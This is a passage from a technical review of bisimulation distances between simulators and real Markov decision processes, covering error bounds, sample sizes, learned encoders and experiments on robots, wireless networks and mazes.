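Tables of states can be very large, so Tao and colleagues also analyse aggregation, which replaces each group of similar states with one representative. Every state in a group takes on its representative's rewards and transitions, and the probability of reaching any state in the group counts toward the probability of reaching the representative.

Write σ̃₁ for the largest bisimulation distance between a simulator state and its representative, measured within the simulator, and σ̃₂ for the same quantity within the real MDP. Merging then changes the distance between any simulator state and any real state by at most

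(σ̃₁ + σ̃₂) / (1 − γ)

The proof compares each MDP with its merged version. Let σ be the largest distance between a state and the same state after merging. A representative keeps its own rewards and transitions, so it can differ from its merged version only through later states, which adds at most γσ. Any other state is at most σ̃ from its representative, so σ ≤ σ̃ + γσ, which gives σ ≤ σ̃/(1−γ). The proof then uses the triangle inequality to add the bounds for the two MDPs. For a single MDP, the bound is 2σ̃/(1−γ). Ferns and colleagues earlier proved a bound of 2σ̃(2+γ)/(1−γ), which is 2.9 times larger at γ = 0.9.

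In the robot example, merging C into G introduces no error, because the two are at distance zero. Merging M into G gives σ̃ = 1.5 in each model, so the formula allows a total error of 30. The true effect is far smaller. The distance between G and M falls from 1.5 to 0, and the distance at A for simulator 1 stays at 1.8. However, merging M into G can change which route is chosen, because it raises the value of the slow route from 7.65 to 9, the value of reaching G with certainty. If the fast route broke the robot 10 per cent of the time, it would be worth 8.1 and would be the better choice, but a policy trained on the merged model would take the slow route and lose 0.45.

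The real state nearest to B is A, at a distance of 7.65. Merging B into A gives a limit of 76.5 for the real model alone, far above the largest possible distance of 10, which is a sign that B should not be merged. The algorithm gives no such warning when it deletes the records that end at B, because the theorem covers only aggregation. The formula also requires σ̃₂, which depends on distances within the unknown real MDP, so an engineer can compute only the simulator's half exactly.

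### How many samples the theory asks for

Even a log that covers every state gives only estimates of the probabilities. Tao and colleagues calculate how many samples are enough to keep the error in the distance below ε with probability 1 − α:

K ≥ ln(2/α) · γ²R̄²|S|² / (2ε²(1−γ)⁴)

Here K is the number of samples for each state and action, |S| is the number of states and R̄ is the largest reward difference. The derivation assumes that the engineer knows the rewards exactly and estimates the transitions of both MDPs from independent samples.

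By the triangle inequality, the error in the distance is at most the distance between the simulator and its estimate plus the distance between reality and its estimate. The total variation bound on namesakes limits both distances. If the allowed error is divided evenly over all next states, every estimated probability must be within ε(1−γ)²/(γR̄|S|) of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of samples needed. It states that a frequency estimated from K samples differs from the true probability by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Kt²).

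For the robot's five states and an error of 1 at 95 per cent confidence, each estimated probability has to be within 0.0022 of the true one, which takes about 373,500 samples per state-action pair. The ten pairs together need about 3.7 million samples, which would take about seven years to collect at one trial a minute.

Even this figure is too low, because the derivation applies Hoeffding's inequality to one outcome at a time, while the guarantee requires all the estimates to be accurate at once. The real model has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 outcomes, so the chance that at least one estimate is off can be up to 50 times the chance for a single estimate. Dividing the allowed 5 per cent chance of error among the 50 estimates replaces ln(2/α) with ln(100/α) and raises the figure to about 770,000. This correction comes from our own check of the proof, not from the paper.

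If the simulator's probabilities are known exactly, the whole error allowance can go to the real model. Each estimate may then be off by twice as much, which cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of four, to about 192,000.

The formula is still very pessimistic for the robot because it allows for every action being random and every error in the estimated probabilities having the largest possible effect. Only the fast action from A is random. The distance for simulator 1 is nine times the real breakdown rate, so estimating the distance to within 1 requires estimating that rate to within 0.11. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 fast runs are enough. This calculation works only because we know which outcomes are possible, which an engineer with a new robot may not know.

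An error of 1 in the distance is also too large for the regret bound to be useful. At γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies the distance by 20, so this error can shift the bound by 20, while no policy can lose more than 10. For a policy trained on a model estimated from data, Tao and colleagues give a separate formula with (1−γ)⁶ in place of (1−γ)⁴. By that formula, limiting the robot's regret to 1 would take about 37 million samples per pair. The discount factor matters even more, since at γ = 0.99, estimating the distance alone to within 1 requires 4.5 billion samples per pair.

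In the paper's experiments on random MDPs, the new bounds on estimation error were consistently tighter than the older ones. However, the experiments simulated estimation by adding random noise to the transition probabilities instead of drawing samples, so they do not test the sample-size formula.

Sampling noise also makes good simulators look worse than they are, because a distance can't be negative. Suppose a simulator is perfect and the engineer estimates the real breakdown rate from 100 fast runs. The estimate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and an error in either direction produces a positive distance, about 0.29 on average. With a log of this size, a difference of 0.1 between two simulators' estimated distances is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

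### What the log leaves out

More samples help only if they cover the right states and actions. A robot that follows a trained policy mostly records that policy's most likely actions, so its log may contain no data on better alternatives.

*PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) studies tasks that end after a fixed number of steps H, with a total reward between 0 and 1. The learner has a simulator with the right rewards but wrong transition probabilities for some state-action pairs, and does not know which pairs. Even if only one pair is wrong, the simulator is useless in the worst case, and no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with a probability above two-thirds unless the number of real runs grows with the number of states.

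The paper illustrates this with a grid world in which a wall separates the robot from the only reward. The real wall has one gate, but the simulator's wall is solid. Hitting the wall ends the run, so the robot has to try each position along it until it finds the gate.

The true bisimulation distance in this example is large, because the robot can earn the reward only if the wall has a gate. An estimate from a log can still be zero. If the wall has 1,000 positions and the robot has tried 100 of them at random, nine logs in ten will contain no trace of the gate. Those logs will look exactly like logs from a world with a solid wall, so no method of estimating the distance can use them to tell the two worlds apart.

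Jiang also gives a condition that rules out such cases. The simulator must stay optimistic while the learner repairs it, meaning that whichever of its wrong transitions we replace with the true ones, the best value in the repaired simulator is at least the best real value. A simulator can start out optimistic and still fail this condition. For example, if it has a gate in the wrong place, its best value at first includes the full reward. But once the robot walks into the real wall there and the learner corrects the error, the simulated wall is solid and the simulator is no longer optimistic.

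Under this condition, the robot can run the best simulated policy, compare its return with the prediction, and correct the simulator where the two disagree. The number of real runs depends on the number of wrong pairs, the length of the task and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. If the engineer can't edit the simulator, a second algorithm ends the simulated run whenever the robot reaches a pair already found to be wrong, so that training avoids those pairs.

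Both algorithms alternate between the simulator and the real system. Jiang proves that no algorithm can achieve the same guarantee if the engineer collects all the data without consulting the simulator, even when the simulator meets the condition. Logs recorded before the simulator existed are data of this kind.

The results are most useful when a simulator is almost right everywhere and badly wrong in a few places, and Jiang acknowledges that this can be unrealistic. For a ten-step task and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the second algorithm counts a pair as wrong when the total variation distance exceeds 0.002. Most physics simulators would be wrong nearly everywhere by that standard, although Jiang also gives a looser definition that ignores errors with little effect on value.

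The delivery robot can have the same problem. Suppose a simulator sets the fast route's breakdown rate at 40 per cent, but the real rate is 10 per cent. Training picks the slow route, which earns exactly the predicted 7.65, so nothing in the log looks wrong, even though the fast route would have earned 8.1. If the simulator had instead set the rate too low, the robot would have tried the fast route and its breakdowns would have revealed the error.

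Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, split the gap between the simulator's policy and the best policy into two parts. One comes from errors in states that the deployed policy visits, and the other from states that it doesn't visit. Updating the model with data from normal operation eventually removes the first part, but the second can remain however long the system runs. In one of their examples, a programme sends vans to test people for HIV. The simulator ranks some neighbourhoods low because little testing has been done there, so the vans stay away and the ranking never changes. In their case study, only deliberate exploration reached the poorly covered region.

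The loss can also grow over time. Parikh and colleagues construct a case in which an untried action slowly improves while the action in use stays the same. A policy that never tries the improving action falls behind by an amount that grows with the square of the running time, no matter how often the engineer refits the model.

The robot can't test for such an error without risking some return. If the simulator were right about the 40 per cent, each fast run would lower the robot's expected return by 7.65 − 5.4 = 2.25. A theorem in the same work implies that a test which catches the error 95 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, must lose at least 0.9 times that amount on average when the simulator is right, or about 2. The actual loss would be higher, because one run can't distinguish a 40 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk that reliably.

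Estimates from logs can be wrong even for actions that the logs contain. Suppose the ramp breaks the robot 5 per cent of the time on dry days and 35 per cent on wet days, and half of all days are wet, so the average is 20 per cent. If the operators used the ramp only on dry days, the rate in the log is 5 per cent, and the estimated distance for simulator 1 is 0.45 instead of 1.8. Parikh and colleagues call this confounding. Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't reduce it, but choosing the route at random on some days does, because the choice on those days doesn't depend on the weather.

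### Distances learned from images

Counting records works only if the robot returns to the same state many times. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so researchers train a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each observation into a short list of numbers. Situations that lead to similar rewards and next situations should get similar numbers.

*BIFROST* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) does this for a simulator and a real robot together. It cuts a log of real runs into short segments. For each segment, it puts the simulator into the same visible starting position, such as joint angles and object positions, and replays the same actions. This gives pairs of simulated and real histories that should be equivalent for the task.

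The encoder takes in the history of observations and actions, since a single image can't show friction or speed. Training combines three objectives:

- **Reward:** a second network has to predict the real reward from the encoded history, whether that history is simulated or real.
- **Dynamics:** a third network has to predict the distribution of the next encoded state.
- **Alignment:** for each pair, the predicted next-state distributions should have a small Wasserstein distance.

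The policy then trains in the simulator, using only the encoded states and the predicted rewards. On the real robot it uses the same encoder without further training.

The objectives correspond to the reward and transition terms of the bisimulation distance, but the result is not the distance that the regret bound requires. The transport cost is the ordinary distance between encoded states, which may be smaller than the difference in their values. The alignment also covers only actions in the log, not the worst action. Because training changes the encoder to make the distance small, a small final value does not show that the simulator was good. An encoder that gave every history the same numbers would have perfect alignment, and mainly the reward objective rules this out.

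Deng and Hanna tested the method on two maze tasks, in which a second simulator stood in for the real world, and on two tasks with a cheap physical robot arm. In one arm task the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in the other it moves to the pose shown in a reference image. Each pair of tasks used 200 runs from the target environment.

| Method | Maze from above, success | Maze from the robot's camera, success | Pushing a block, success | Matching a pose, joint error |
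|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator policy, unchanged | 19% | 3% | 18% | 10.4° |
| Training on target data only | 46% | 16% | 25% | 9.2° |
| Separate corrections for images and physics (BDA) | 67% | 34% | 42% | 8.2° |
| Imitating expert runs from both environments | 59% | 37% | 33% | 9.2° |
| Reinforcement learning on logs from both | 63% | 17% | 28% | 11.8° |
| BIFROST | 68% | 50% | 50% | 7.6° |

BIFROST did best on every task, but its lead was clear only in the maze with the robot's own camera, where both the images and the physics differed between the two simulators. The robot-arm results average only three training runs, and the 8-point lead over BDA in block pushing is about as large as the variation between runs.

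Another experiment, on the maze with the robot's camera, supports comparing whole distributions. When Deng and Hanna aligned only the average predicted next state, the policy's return in the target environment fell from 0.25 to 0.13, although its return in the training simulator rose slightly. They suggest that the encoder could still tell the two environments apart by the spread of the predictions, which this version did not align.

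The method has trouble with tasks where a tiny difference changes the outcome. If the real gripper closes on an object and the simulated one slips, the two histories no longer match, but training still pushes their encodings to be similar. The paired log also limits what the encoder learns. During training in the simulator, the policy may reach situations missing from the log, where the encoding is unreliable and the policy can exploit its errors.

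Missing data causes a more general problem for learned distances. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zang, Li and colleagues, examines why encoders trained with bisimulation objectives do well when the robot keeps collecting data but often do poorly on a fixed log. These methods train the network only to be consistent with the recursive formula from one step to the next, without access to the true distance. If the data cover every transition, a network that is consistent everywhere has the right distances.

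If the log has gaps, a network can satisfy the bisimulation equation on every logged transition and still give wrong distances. Suppose two states both have a reward of 0, and the log shows where each one leads but nothing after that. The network can set the distance between the next states to 10 and the distance between the first two to 0.9 × 10 = 9. This satisfies the equation exactly, even if all these states are equivalent and the true distance is 0. The network can also underestimate the distance. If one state leads to G and the other to B, and the log ends there, a network that sets both the distance between G and B and the distance between the first two states to 0 also satisfies the equation, although the true distance between the first two is 9.

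Zang and colleagues change the training objective so that the network relies less on pairs of states outside the log. Ordinary training penalizes high and low estimates equally. Their version uses a weight τ between 0 and 1 and penalizes low estimates more when τ is above one half. In a deterministic environment, as τ approaches 1, the learned distance approaches the largest distance over the actions in the log. They also rescale the rewards, because some of these networks can represent only a limited range of distances and may otherwise give nearly all states the same encoding. The two changes improved results for two existing methods, one of them *MICo*, on standard logged datasets, but they cannot supply transitions missing from the log.

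## Testing whether the distance predicts real performance

The regret theorem puts an upper limit on the real loss, but that limit can hold for every simulator even if the one with the smallest distance isn't the best one to train in. Only experiments can show whether the distance predicts real performance, and their design is much the same on any system. Researchers compute the distance for each of many simulators, train a policy in each, run every policy on the real system, and compare the distances with the real losses.

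### When the bound holds and the prediction is poor

Five simulators of the delivery robot illustrate the difference. All five model the rewards and the slow route correctly, and they differ only in how often the fast route breaks the robot. The real rate is 20 per cent.

| Simulated breakdown rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at A | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
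| Bound on regret | 36 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 45 |
| Regret of the trained policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound holds for all five simulators, but the distance predicts real performance less reliably. The simulator with the largest distance underestimates the fast route, so a policy trained in it takes the slow route, which is the right choice.

The usual way to put a number on this is the Pearson correlation. If xᵢ is the distance of simulator i, yᵢ is its regret, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

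r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. For the five simulators it is 0.26. If we leave out the 45 per cent simulator, it rises to 0.85, although the distances of the other four do not change. The correlation therefore depends on the pool of simulators as well as on the predictor. The distance will look better in a pool where most simulators are too optimistic than in one where some are too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

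Rank correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so the smallest distance becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and so on. It is high when a predictor gets the order right, even if the relation is curved. Here it is 0.29 with all five simulators and 0.89 without the 45 per cent one.

Both correlations ignore how much a wrong order costs. The mean maximum rank violation, which the builders of the SIMPLER simulator introduced for comparing robot policies, takes that into account:

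MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ { |yᵢ − yⱼ| if the predictor puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0 }

For each candidate, we find the wrongly ordered pair that includes it and has the largest real difference, and then we average these differences over the N candidates. In the example, the 45 per cent simulator has a larger distance than the 0 and 10 per cent ones but a regret that is 0.45 lower. These three simulators each get a violation of 0.45 and the other two get none, so the average is 0.27. The best possible value is zero, and the average has the same units as the regret.

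An engineer who will train in only one simulator can more directly measure how much performance they lose by choosing the one with the smallest distance. In this pool, that choice loses nothing, while a random choice loses 0.18 on average. So the distance can be useful for selecting a simulator even where its correlation with regret is weak.

The number of candidates also matters, because a correlation measured over few of them is imprecise. The likelihood score for robot hands described earlier had a rank correlation of 0.81 over eight policy snapshots, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.97. With 300 candidates, a correlation of 0.8 would have an interval of about 0.76 to 0.84.

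### Random MDPs

The most extensive check of the regret bound uses randomly generated MDPs. Tao and colleagues gave each one 20 states and five actions, and each action could lead to half of the states. In each trial they generated a source MDP to represent the simulator and a target MDP to represent reality. They computed the best policy for the source, ran it in the target, and recorded the largest regret over all states. Their conference paper has 100 trials for each discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The December 2025 version repeats the test at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

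The bound was above the regret in every trial. A correct theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the program is consistent with the theorem. The plots show regret and bound in order of trial number, so a reader can't see whether trials with a larger bound also had a larger regret.

The random trials are more informative about the unproved rule that regret stays below twice the largest distance. None of the 300 trials in the later version violated the rule, so it probably fails in fewer than about 1 per cent of random MDPs of this kind.

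The trials also included an older measure as a baseline. In *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2016) compute the same recursive distance between states, then reduce these distances to one number for the pair of MDPs. They give every state equal probability, 1/|S|, and find the smallest average distance needed to transport the states of one MDP onto those of the other. This number is also a Wasserstein distance, but between two sets of states rather than two predictions of the next state. Tao and colleagues rejected the measure as a bound because it fell below the regret too often in their trials.

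The delivery robot shows how that can happen. In simulator 1, four of the five states match their real counterparts exactly and A is 1.8 away from its own, so the optimal transport distance is 1.8/5 = 0.36. The regret is 0.45. If the building had 95 more places that the simulator modeled perfectly, the distance would be at most 0.018, but the regret would still be 0.45. An average over states can't bound a loss that comes from one state. This isn't a flaw in an average meant for ranking, and Song and colleagues never proposed theirs as a bound.

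### A simulated network

Two experiments by the same group are closer to the engineer's situation. In both, the simulator is a "digital twin", a virtual copy of a wireless network where a policy can train without disturbing real users.

In the earlier study, Tao and colleagues looked at admission control, which means deciding which service requests a network should accept. Their network had three slices, or virtual networks that share the same equipment: one for fast mobile broadband, one for messages from large numbers of machines, and one for traffic that tolerates almost no delay. Requests arrived at random and waited in a queue until the policy admitted them or they expired. The state was the number of queued requests and running services, the action was how many requests to admit to each slice, and the reward was the expected profit.

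The "real" network was a simulation with the correct settings, and the digital twins contained errors. The researchers trained a policy in each twin with PPO, a standard algorithm, and ran it in the correct simulation. Since they could not compute the best possible policy, they measured each policy's performance loss against a policy trained directly in the correct simulation. They compared long-term average rewards, although the theorem is about discounted rewards.

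They ran hundreds of tests in which only the profit per request was wrong, and the worst loss grew roughly in proportion to the error. When they varied the arrival rates and service times instead, the worst loss grew almost linearly with the total variation distance. There were too many states to check them all, so they took the largest total variation distance over a few representative states.

The two tests show that the reward error and the total variation distance, both one-step quantities, track the worst loss in one task. Neither test involved the recursive distance.

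We should also expect a linear worst case from almost any sensible measure of error, because if the simulator is wrong by e about the difference in value between two actions, one decision can lose at most e. Many simulators with the same error will lose nothing, so an engineer's single simulator could have any loss from zero to the worst case.

### A real network

The main evidence for the distance comes from a physical testbed that Tao and colleagues describe in a December 2025 paper. The testbed network served three users with different kinds of traffic: a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. The task was to allocate the network's resources from moment to moment, and the score was the total throughput, the data rate summed over the users.

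The researchers collected operating data from the testbed and used it to generate hundreds of candidate simulators, each an MDP learned from data. For every candidate they

1. estimated its distance from the real network, using the log-based algorithm from the previous section,
2. trained a policy in it until the policy stopped improving, and
3. ran that policy on the testbed and recorded its regret, the throughput lost compared with the best policy.

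As a baseline they also computed the total-variation substitute, d_TV, which weighs one-step errors without following their consequences.

The maximum regret rose with the bisimulation distance, and the paper calls the relation strong and approximately linear. Regret also rose with d_TV, but d_TV was visibly worse at separating good simulators from bad ones. Tao and colleagues attribute this difference to the recursion in the bisimulation distance, which accumulates the long-term effects of an error. They conclude that one can use the distance to pick out the better simulators before training a policy.

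The design has several strengths. The policies ran on physical equipment and did not learn further after deployment, and the distance did not depend on how any of them performed. The pool of policies was large enough to estimate a correlation precisely.

However, the paper describes the relation only in words and a plot. It gives no Pearson or rank correlation for either measure, and it doesn't report the regret of the simulator with the smallest distance. The strength of the correlation matters when choosing a simulator. Suppose there are 300 candidates, and distance and regret both follow a normal distribution. The candidate with the smallest distance would have a regret about 2.6 standard deviations below the average if the correlation were 0.9, but only about 1.4 below if it were 0.5. A plot could show a rising cloud of points in either case.

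It is also unclear what "maximum" means in "maximum policy regret". The theorem uses the largest regret over all states, but researchers can't easily start a working network in every possible state. If "maximum" instead means the worst of several simulators at a similar distance, as in the admission-control study, the straight line describes only the highest regret at each distance, and the points below it could be widely scattered.

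The reference policy for regret is a smaller concern. Nobody knows the best possible policy for a real network, so regret is presumably measured against the best policy the researchers found. A better reference would raise every regret by the same amount, so it would not change the correlations and would matter only for checking whether the bound holds.

How the pool of candidates was produced matters more, as the five delivery-robot simulators show. The paper doesn't explain what made the candidates differ. If some were built from more data, they would be closer to the real network and also produce better policies, so nearly any measure of accuracy would correlate with regret. d_TV showed the same upward trend, which fits this explanation. The paper also doesn't say whether the candidates were built from the same data used to estimate the distances. If they were, a candidate that copied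 chance patterns in the log would get a smaller distance for doing so.

All the candidates were models learned from the network's own data. A hand-built simulator can be wrong in a different way, such as by omitting a physical effect, and the experiment doesn't test whether the distance would detect such an error.

The advantage over d_TV is the more interesting result, because both measures were tested on the same candidates and deployments. This may be partly because a model learned from limited data almost always gets some rare state badly wrong. The largest one-step error, which d_TV measures, is then close to its ceiling for good and bad candidates alike, so it barely distinguishes them. The bisimulation distance also takes a maximum, but misplacing probability between equivalent states adds nothing to it, even when the error is large.

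D_TV is still a weak baseline. Tao and colleagues did not compare the distance with the likelihood of held-out data or with replay error, the measures engineers are most likely to use already. They also did not compare it with one-step error weighted by how often a policy visits each state.

### Older tests on mazes

Researchers had tested similar distances for years before the wireless experiments, mostly on small mazes and for transfer learning, in which a program uses what it learned from one task to solve a new one faster. A distance between MDPs could help the program choose which old task to learn from.

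Song and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the table of state distances to one number. The first is the equal-share transport cost described above, which they call the Kantorovich metric. The second is the Hausdorff metric, applied here to the states of the two MDPs instead of actions.

Song and colleagues give the example of a four-square maze and a second maze in which one of the four squares is blocked. The goal is worth 10. The Hausdorff distance between the two mazes is 20, because one open square in the first maze is 20 away from every square in the second. The Kantorovich distance is 8.75, because that square carries only a quarter of the weight. They call such a square an outlier and argue that it makes two similar tasks look unrelated.

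The outlier here comes from matching actions by name. The robot moves down from that square to reach the goal, but in the second maze it can only enter the goal by moving right. If each action could match its closest counterpart, the distance between the two squares next to the goal would be small.

The main test used a random 10 × 10 maze as the target and a series of source mazes at various distances from it. The values learned in each source served as the starting point for learning in the target, which was repeated 50 times and averaged. With the Kantorovich metric, performance got worse as the distance grew. Value iteration, which computes the optimal values directly, needed more sweeps, and Q-learning, which learns them by trial and error, earned less reward in its first 50 episodes. The paper shows scatter plots with rough fitted curves but no coefficients. The Hausdorff metric showed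 no such relation between distance and performance.

A second test drew 100 random source mazes and transferred values from the nearest ones. Without transfer, value iteration converged after 20 sweeps. Starting with values from each of the four nearest mazes, it took 1, 11, 15 and 14 sweeps under the Kantorovich metric and 1, 11, 14 and 14 under the Hausdorff metric. Both metrics found useful sources, but without results from randomly chosen sources, we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing nearby mazes and how much from starting with any solved maze.

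Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues ran a larger study of the same type in *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used mazes of 9 × 9 and 13 × 13 squares, with a reward of 1 or 100 at the goal, and with or without random rotation of the source mazes. Each of the eight conditions had its own target maze and 100 source mazes. For each source-target pair, they counted how many times the program reached the goal in its first 2,500 steps after transfer, averaged over 50 runs.

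Their distance between states, called SS2, matches each action to its closest counterpart. They reduced it to a single number in two ways, using the same two metrics as Song and colleagues, and neither number correlated with transfer performance.

The state distances were still useful, however. Ashcraft and colleagues used them to decide which values to copy from which square, and the new program learned faster than it did with Song and colleagues' state distances or with a baseline that treated all squares as equally similar. Matching actions was important. Rotating the mazes made a highly significant difference to performance when they copied values from the nearest state without matching actions, but had no significant effect when they also matched actions. They concluded that the table of state distances contained the information and that reducing it to one number lost it.

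### Why the results disagree

Song and colleagues found a relation between real performance and the Kantorovich metric, but none with the Hausdorff metric. Ashcraft and colleagues found no relation with either. Tao and colleagues found a strong relation on the testbed. The distance in their theorem is close to the Hausdorff metric, because it is the largest distance from a real state to the simulator state that stands in for it. If the testbed used this maximum, as the theorem suggests, then a measure close to the Hausdorff metric predicted performance on a real network, although the Hausdorff metric did not predict it in either maze study.

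Much of the conflict probably comes from different meanings of "transfer". In the mazes, the program keeps learning in the new task, so a bad starting value in one square causes only a small delay before learning corrects it. The total delay depends on how many squares have bad values, which an average over squares describes fairly well. The policy on the testbed no longer learns, so if it chooses the wrong action in one important state, it repeats the mistake every time. A maximum is better suited to finding such a state. None of these studies tried both the average and the maximum on both kinds of transfer.

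Both maze studies also discounted future differences much too heavily when computing the distance. The constant that carries the distance from one step to the next was 0.5, while the learning programs had a discount factor of 0.9. The shortest route across the smaller mazes of Ashcraft and colleagues takes 16 moves. A reward 16 moves away keeps 18.5 per cent of its value for the learner, but a difference that far ahead can change the distance by at most 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.0015 per cent of its maximum. The distances therefore depend almost entirely on the area around the goal, which could explain why a number built from them failed to predict how fast a program learns to cross the maze. The low constant also means that the distances don't limit the difference in value between two states, because that guarantee requires the constant to be at least as large as the learner's discount factor.

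Song and colleagues had the same mismatch and still found a relation, so the choice of tasks may have mattered too. They picked source mazes that covered a wide range of distances, from nearly identical obstacles to quite different ones. Ashcraft and colleagues drew their mazes at random, and random mazes may all be about equally far from the target. A narrow range weakens the correlation. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 over a wide range, it drops to about 0.41 among candidates whose distances have a third of the original spread, even though the relation and the scatter around it are the same. An engineer whose simulators are all fairly good would have the same problem.

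The Cantor–Kantorovich metric, which Banse, Renganathan and Jungers proposed in 2024, doesn't need a table of state distances. It compares the distributions of whole runs and treats two runs as closer the longer they agree from the start. Their paper reports numerical evidence that the metric could predict how well transfer learning will work. However, it has no direct link to reward, and runs that differ early can still earn the same return.

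### How well simulated scores track real ones

For physical robots, researchers usually run the same policies in simulation and in reality instead of computing the distance. Agreement between the two is currently moderate to good but varies a great deal between simulators, as the studies in the first section showed. In the 2026 comparison of five policies on tabletop tasks, for example, the average rank agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.70.

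These figures couldn't be compared directly with the testbed result even if Tao and colleagues had published a coefficient, because the robot studies rank policies using a fixed simulator, while the testbed study ranks simulators using a fixed training method. The ordinary bisimulation distance gives one number per simulator, so it would make the same prediction for all five tabletop policies and couldn't rank them. The on-policy distance would give each policy its own number, but it bounds the performance gap, not the score, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

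Repeating the testbed experiment with a robot arm would take 6,000 real trials, assuming 300 simulators and 20 trials for each trained policy. At one minute per trial, including the time to reset the scene, that is 100 hours of continuous work. A wireless network doesn't need anyone to reset a scene between trials, which may be why the distance had its first large real-world test on one. A robot experiment with only 20 or 30 simulators could still be informative if some were optimistic and some pessimistic, because the delivery robot example shows that the distance is most likely to rank candidates wrongly when simulators are pessimistic.

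## When the prediction misleads, and what to do with the number

A simulator can transfer perfectly despite a large bisimulation distance, because the distance includes differences that don't change any decision. A policy can also fail on the real system when the distance is zero, because the theory assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the real system is an MDP with the states the engineer specified. Engineers can check for signs of most of these errors before deployment.

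### A closer simulator that transfers worse

The delivery robot's simulator 2 has exactly the real transitions, but it gives 0.3 too much reward at every step. A mistake in the reward code could cause this. Every policy then scores 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 more in simulation than in reality. In simulation, the slow route scores 10.65 and the fast route 10.2, so training picks the slow route, which is the right choice and has a regret of 0.

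Every state of simulator 2 is nevertheless at distance 3.0 from the real state of the same name. The reward difference is 0.3 and the optimal transport plan leaves all the probability in place, so d = 0.3 + 0.9d, which gives d = 3.0. Simulator 1, in which the fast route never fails, is only 1.8 from reality, but its policy loses 0.45. Choosing the simulator with the smaller distance would therefore mean choosing the worse one. The regret bounds, 60 for simulator 2 and 36 for simulator 1, both hold but don't help with this choice.

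Simulator 2 overvalues both routes by 3.0, while simulator 1 overvalues only the fast route, by 1.8. Such errors can change which action the policy learns to take only if they differ between actions.

In a task that never ends, the engineer can therefore subtract a constant from the simulator's rewards before computing the distance, and the regret theorem still applies to the trained policy. The best constant gives the smallest distance. For simulator 2, it is 0.3, which reduces the distance to 0. No constant lowers the largest distance for simulator 1, so the distances now rank the simulators correctly. The correction is unsafe if the extra reward stops when the task ends, because a robot that earns 0.3 for every unfinished step can collect more reward by taking longer.

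### When an irrelevant action sets the maximum

Suppose the robot at A can also reverse, and there is a drop behind it. If the real robot reverses, it falls and breaks. The simulator has a wall there instead, so the simulated robot stays at A. The simulator is otherwise perfect.

Reversing is a bad choice in both models. In the simulator it wastes a step and is worth 0.9 × 7.65 = 6.89, and in reality it is worth 0. Training picks the slow route, and the regret is 0. But the distance at A is the maximum over actions, and for reversing it compares the simulated A with the real B. These are 7.65 apart, so the distance at A is 6.89 and the bound on regret is 138.

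To find such cases, a program should report the distance along with the state and action that set the maximum. If no one wants the robot to take that action, the engineer can block it in the controller and delete it from both models. In this example, the distance then falls to 0. Blocking an action hurts performance only if the best real policy needs it, so the engineer has to rule that out some other way, such as by looking at the drop.

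The distance at the robot's starting state is less sensitive to errors in remote states than the theorem's maximum over all states. If two corresponding states 20 steps from the start are 5 apart, and the models agree up to that point, the difference adds at most 5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.6, to the distance at the start.

### A limit for the policy that will run

The on-policy distance, which compares the two models only under the policy's own actions, removes much of the remaining slack. The proof of the regret theorem splits the regret into three differences, and the factor 1/(1−γ) enters only through the last one, between the policy's simulated and real values. The on-policy distance of Tao and colleagues limits that difference directly. By the triangle inequality, for a real state s′ and the simulator state s that stands in for it, the regret at s′ is at most

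d(s, s′) + [V₁*(s) − V₁^π(s)] + d_π(s, s′)

For simulator 1 and the fast policy this is 1.8 + 0 + 1.8 = 3.6, a tenth of the theorem's 36. The earlier limit of 3.6 applied only to robots that make a single choice that matters, but this version has no such condition. It holds even for the robot at the hatch, which loses 0.80 by trying the same blocked move forever. There the worst-case distance is 0.0405 and the on-policy distance is 0.7605, which gives a limit of 0.801. With γ = 0.99, the limit for simulator 1 is 39.6 rather than the theorem's 3,960, which keeps it below the largest possible loss of 100.

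| | Regret | Distance at A | Theorem's bound | On-policy distance | Three-term limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 36 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Simulator 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 60 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Simulator 2, offset removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator with a wall behind the robot | 0 | 6.89 | 138 | 0 | 6.89 |

The wall simulator still gets a limit of 6.89 because regret compares the policy with every alternative, so the worst-case distance has to cover them all.

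An engineer choosing among a few known policies can ignore the worst-case distance, because each policy's real return lies within its on-policy distance of its simulated return. In simulator 1, the fast policy has a simulated return of 9 and an on-policy distance of 1.8, so its real return is between 7.2 and 10.8. The slow policy's real return is exactly 7.65. Choosing fast over slow can lose at most 7.65 − 7.2 = 0.45, which is the true regret. Picking the policy with the highest lower limit correctly selects the slow policy, even though the fast one has the higher return in simulator 1.

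The worst-case distance can't replace the on-policy distance in this calculation. *MICo* gives an example of two states that are 1/(1−γ) apart by the worst-case distance, but a policy that takes different actions in the two states earns returns that differ by k/(1−γ), where the reward k can be arbitrarily large.

### What the on-policy distance costs

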